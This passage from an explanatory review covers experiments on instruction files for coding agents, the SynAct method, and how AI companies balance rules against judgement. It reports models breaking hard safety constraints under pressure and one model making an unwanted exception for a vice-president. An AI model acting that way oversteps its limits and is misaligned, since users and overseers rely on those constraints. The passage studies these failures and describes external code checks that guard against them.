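Zhang and colleagues tested whether written rules improve the work of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems with automatic tests for the solutions. The agent first tried each problem three times without rules. The researchers kept the 58 problems that it solved once or twice, because rules were unlikely to visibly change the results on problems it always or never solved. They then varied only the instruction file. The study took more than 5,000 runs, including the first stage.

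| Rules in the instruction file | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Best practices chosen by the researchers | 63.8% |
| Three files drawn at random from GitHub | 63.8% |
| Popular files | 60.3% |
| Popular files with their sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Files for the same kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Files for the wrong kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Original CLAUDE.md files, with no change of format | 56.9% |

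Zhang and colleagues conclude that having rules matters far more than their content, perhaps because any set of instructions makes the agent work more carefully. However, none of the seven files was significantly better than no rules. The main statistical evidence is that all seven beat the baseline, but they were all compared with the same single set of 58 runs. In the next experiment, which averaged three sets, the agent solved 60.3 per cent without any rules. That matches the result for the popular files and is higher than four of the others, so much of the apparent benefit may come from one baseline that was low by chance.

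The number of rules made no clear difference, as the agent solved between 59 and 67 per cent of the problems with anywhere from 0 to 50 rules. This is compatible with Eliav's results, because an agent could ignore most of 50 rules and still pass SWE-bench's tests, which check whether the software works and not whether the agent obeyed its instructions.

Rules about process, such as what to do when a test fails, gave the best result of any type, at 63.8 per cent. Rules about code style gave 56.9 per cent and rules about software architecture 53.4 per cent, but these differences weren't significant either.

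To find out which rules helped, the researchers removed each of 18 rules in turn and tested the agent on 35 of the problems. Without the rule against refactoring (reorganizing) unrelated code, the agent solved seven fewer problems. It solved three fewer without the ban on new dependencies (outside software that the code would rely on) and two fewer without the ban on changing unrelated files. Four positive instructions seemed to do harm, because the agent did better without them. These were to read the test files, follow the existing style, handle edge cases and preserve compatibility. The other 11 rules, including two prohibitions, had little effect.

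Zhang and colleagues therefore advise people to write prohibitions rather than positive instructions. The evidence is thin, because a difference of two problems counted as an effect and the pattern disappears when the threshold is ten percentage points. The ban on new dependencies also did badly when it was the only rule. The agent failed four of 17 problems that it normally solved, although about two of those failures would be expected by chance.

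The experiment also left out project-specific facts, which make up most of the rules people write. These are probably the most useful rules, since a model can't work out from general knowledge where a company keeps its access keys.

### One general rule from many failures

Somebody still has to discover which instructions a model needs. Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SynAct*, describe a way to do this with very little of an expert's time:

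1. The agent tries each training task eight times.
2. A program finds points where several runs reached the same situation but took different actions. It calculates how much the choice of action reveals about where the run ended, using the same information gain that a decision-tree program uses to choose a condition.
3. The expert receives the highest-scoring decision from each task, all in one batch. The expert then writes a general convention of two to four lines and describes the mistake it should prevent.
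4. The agent tries a new task without the convention. If it fails, the agent's model checks the attempt for that mistake, and if it finds it, the agent tries again with the convention.

Suppose that in eight runs of a crafting game, four collect the ingredients first and four start crafting immediately. If the two groups end with different items, the information gain is 1 bit, the highest possible for an even split. If all eight runs end with the same item, the gain is zero, and the expert would waste time on that decision.

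In the real crafting test, the expert saw 49 decisions and wrote a convention without naming any particular item. One line was an instruction for the agent to check that it had all the ingredients before crafting anything. The success rate of one model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 46.6 to 58.0 per cent.

Across four benchmarks and four small or medium-sized models, SynAct's average gain was 8.3 percentage points after one batch and 11.7 in the best of ten rounds. The second figure is optimistic because Liu and colleagues picked the best round by its test results. Four rival methods had access to the same expert, and none gained more than one point on average. One of them consulted the expert 50 times per run and another 100 times, while SynAct consulted it once per round.

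Part of SynAct's advantage comes from giving the agent the convention only after it has failed. The convention therefore can't turn a success into a failure, but this requires some way of knowing that the first attempt failed. When two rival methods used the same arrangement, they gained 4.6 and 5.0 points, against 8.2 for SynAct in the same comparison. Selecting decisions carefully mattered less, since a random selection did about as well after one round.

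The "expert" in SynAct was Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody has measured how much work the task would be for a person. One batch was about 27,000 characters long, and Liu and colleagues think a person could read it in minutes. R1's experts spent about an hour on each order, and the pathologists who used ripple-down rules spent about two minutes on each correction. SynAct's expert covers dozens of cases at once, but its broad advice may not fix any particular case.

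### Rules or judgement?

AI companies face the same choice between specific rules and general advice when they decide how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between having a model follow clear rules and decision procedures and cultivating good judgement and sound values that it can apply in context.

Anthropic mainly relies on its model Claude's judgement rather than on rules. It accepts that rules can make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, but a model may apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated, or follow them too rigidly. The company wants Claude to understand the reasons for its instructions so that it can extend them to new cases. Anthropic keeps absolute rules, which it calls hard constraints, for some high-stakes actions that Claude should never take.

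OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI gives every policy and instruction in it a level of authority, and higher levels take priority over lower ones. A user's request for a humorous insult normally overrides a default policy against abuse, but no user can override the limits on helping to build a bomb. The Model Spec therefore has a fairly small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults. OpenAI says this arrangement is meant to give users and developers as much freedom and control as safety allows. The levels of authority are a form of conflict resolution that ranks instructions partly by who gave them.

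Anthropic and OpenAI both use fixed rules where a mistake would do the most damage, but their models don't always obey them. *BMMS* (2026) reports how often models broke such rules under pressure. Claude Haiku broke none of the hard constraints in Anthropic's constitution, while Claude Sonnet broke 9.1 per cent of them at least once. OpenAI's older GPT-4o broke 41.5 per cent of a sample of hard constraints from the Model Spec, and a newer OpenAI model broke 31.7 per cent.

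### Which of the old difficulties return?

People who write instructions in English don't need certainty factors or a formal definition of every property. They can also leave out many of the obvious exceptions that McCarthy thought no one could list in full. But they still have to think of the exceptions that are specific to one organization. A model may also make exceptions that nobody wants, as GPT-5.5 did for the vice-president.

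Written instructions can conflict just as rules can, and the conflicts are harder to check for. The program that checked ONCOCIN's rules could list every combination of conditions because each property had a fixed set of values, which English sentences don't have. Huang and colleagues put contradictory instructions in different places and recorded which one the models followed. System prompts, project files and user requests tied for first place across nine older models, ahead of the descriptions of tools and skills, but only six of the nine showed exactly that order.

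The position of an instruction can affect whether a model follows it, even when nothing contradicts it. When Eliav moved the same 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, Claude Haiku followed 6.6 percentage points more of them and Gemini Flash followed 8.7 points fewer. People who write instructions now have to learn how a particular model behaves, much as MYCIN's experts sometimes had to know how the control code would use their rules.

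Those habits can change with the next model, so somebody has to check whether the old instructions still help. This is in addition to the upkeep that any rule base needs, such as correcting every file that names the old HR director when a new one takes over. Zhang and colleagues predict that advice on how to write code will lose its value as models improve, and that rules about an organization's own priorities will last longer, but they tested only one model.

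For rules that must never fail, Panavas and colleagues recommend ordinary code that runs outside the model and checks an action before it happens. Such code could stop an agent from closing an employee's accounts unless the company's records contained an authorization from one of the two named people. The model could still read the emails and prepare the paperwork. But somebody would again have to decide what counts as an authorization and store authorizations where a program can check them.
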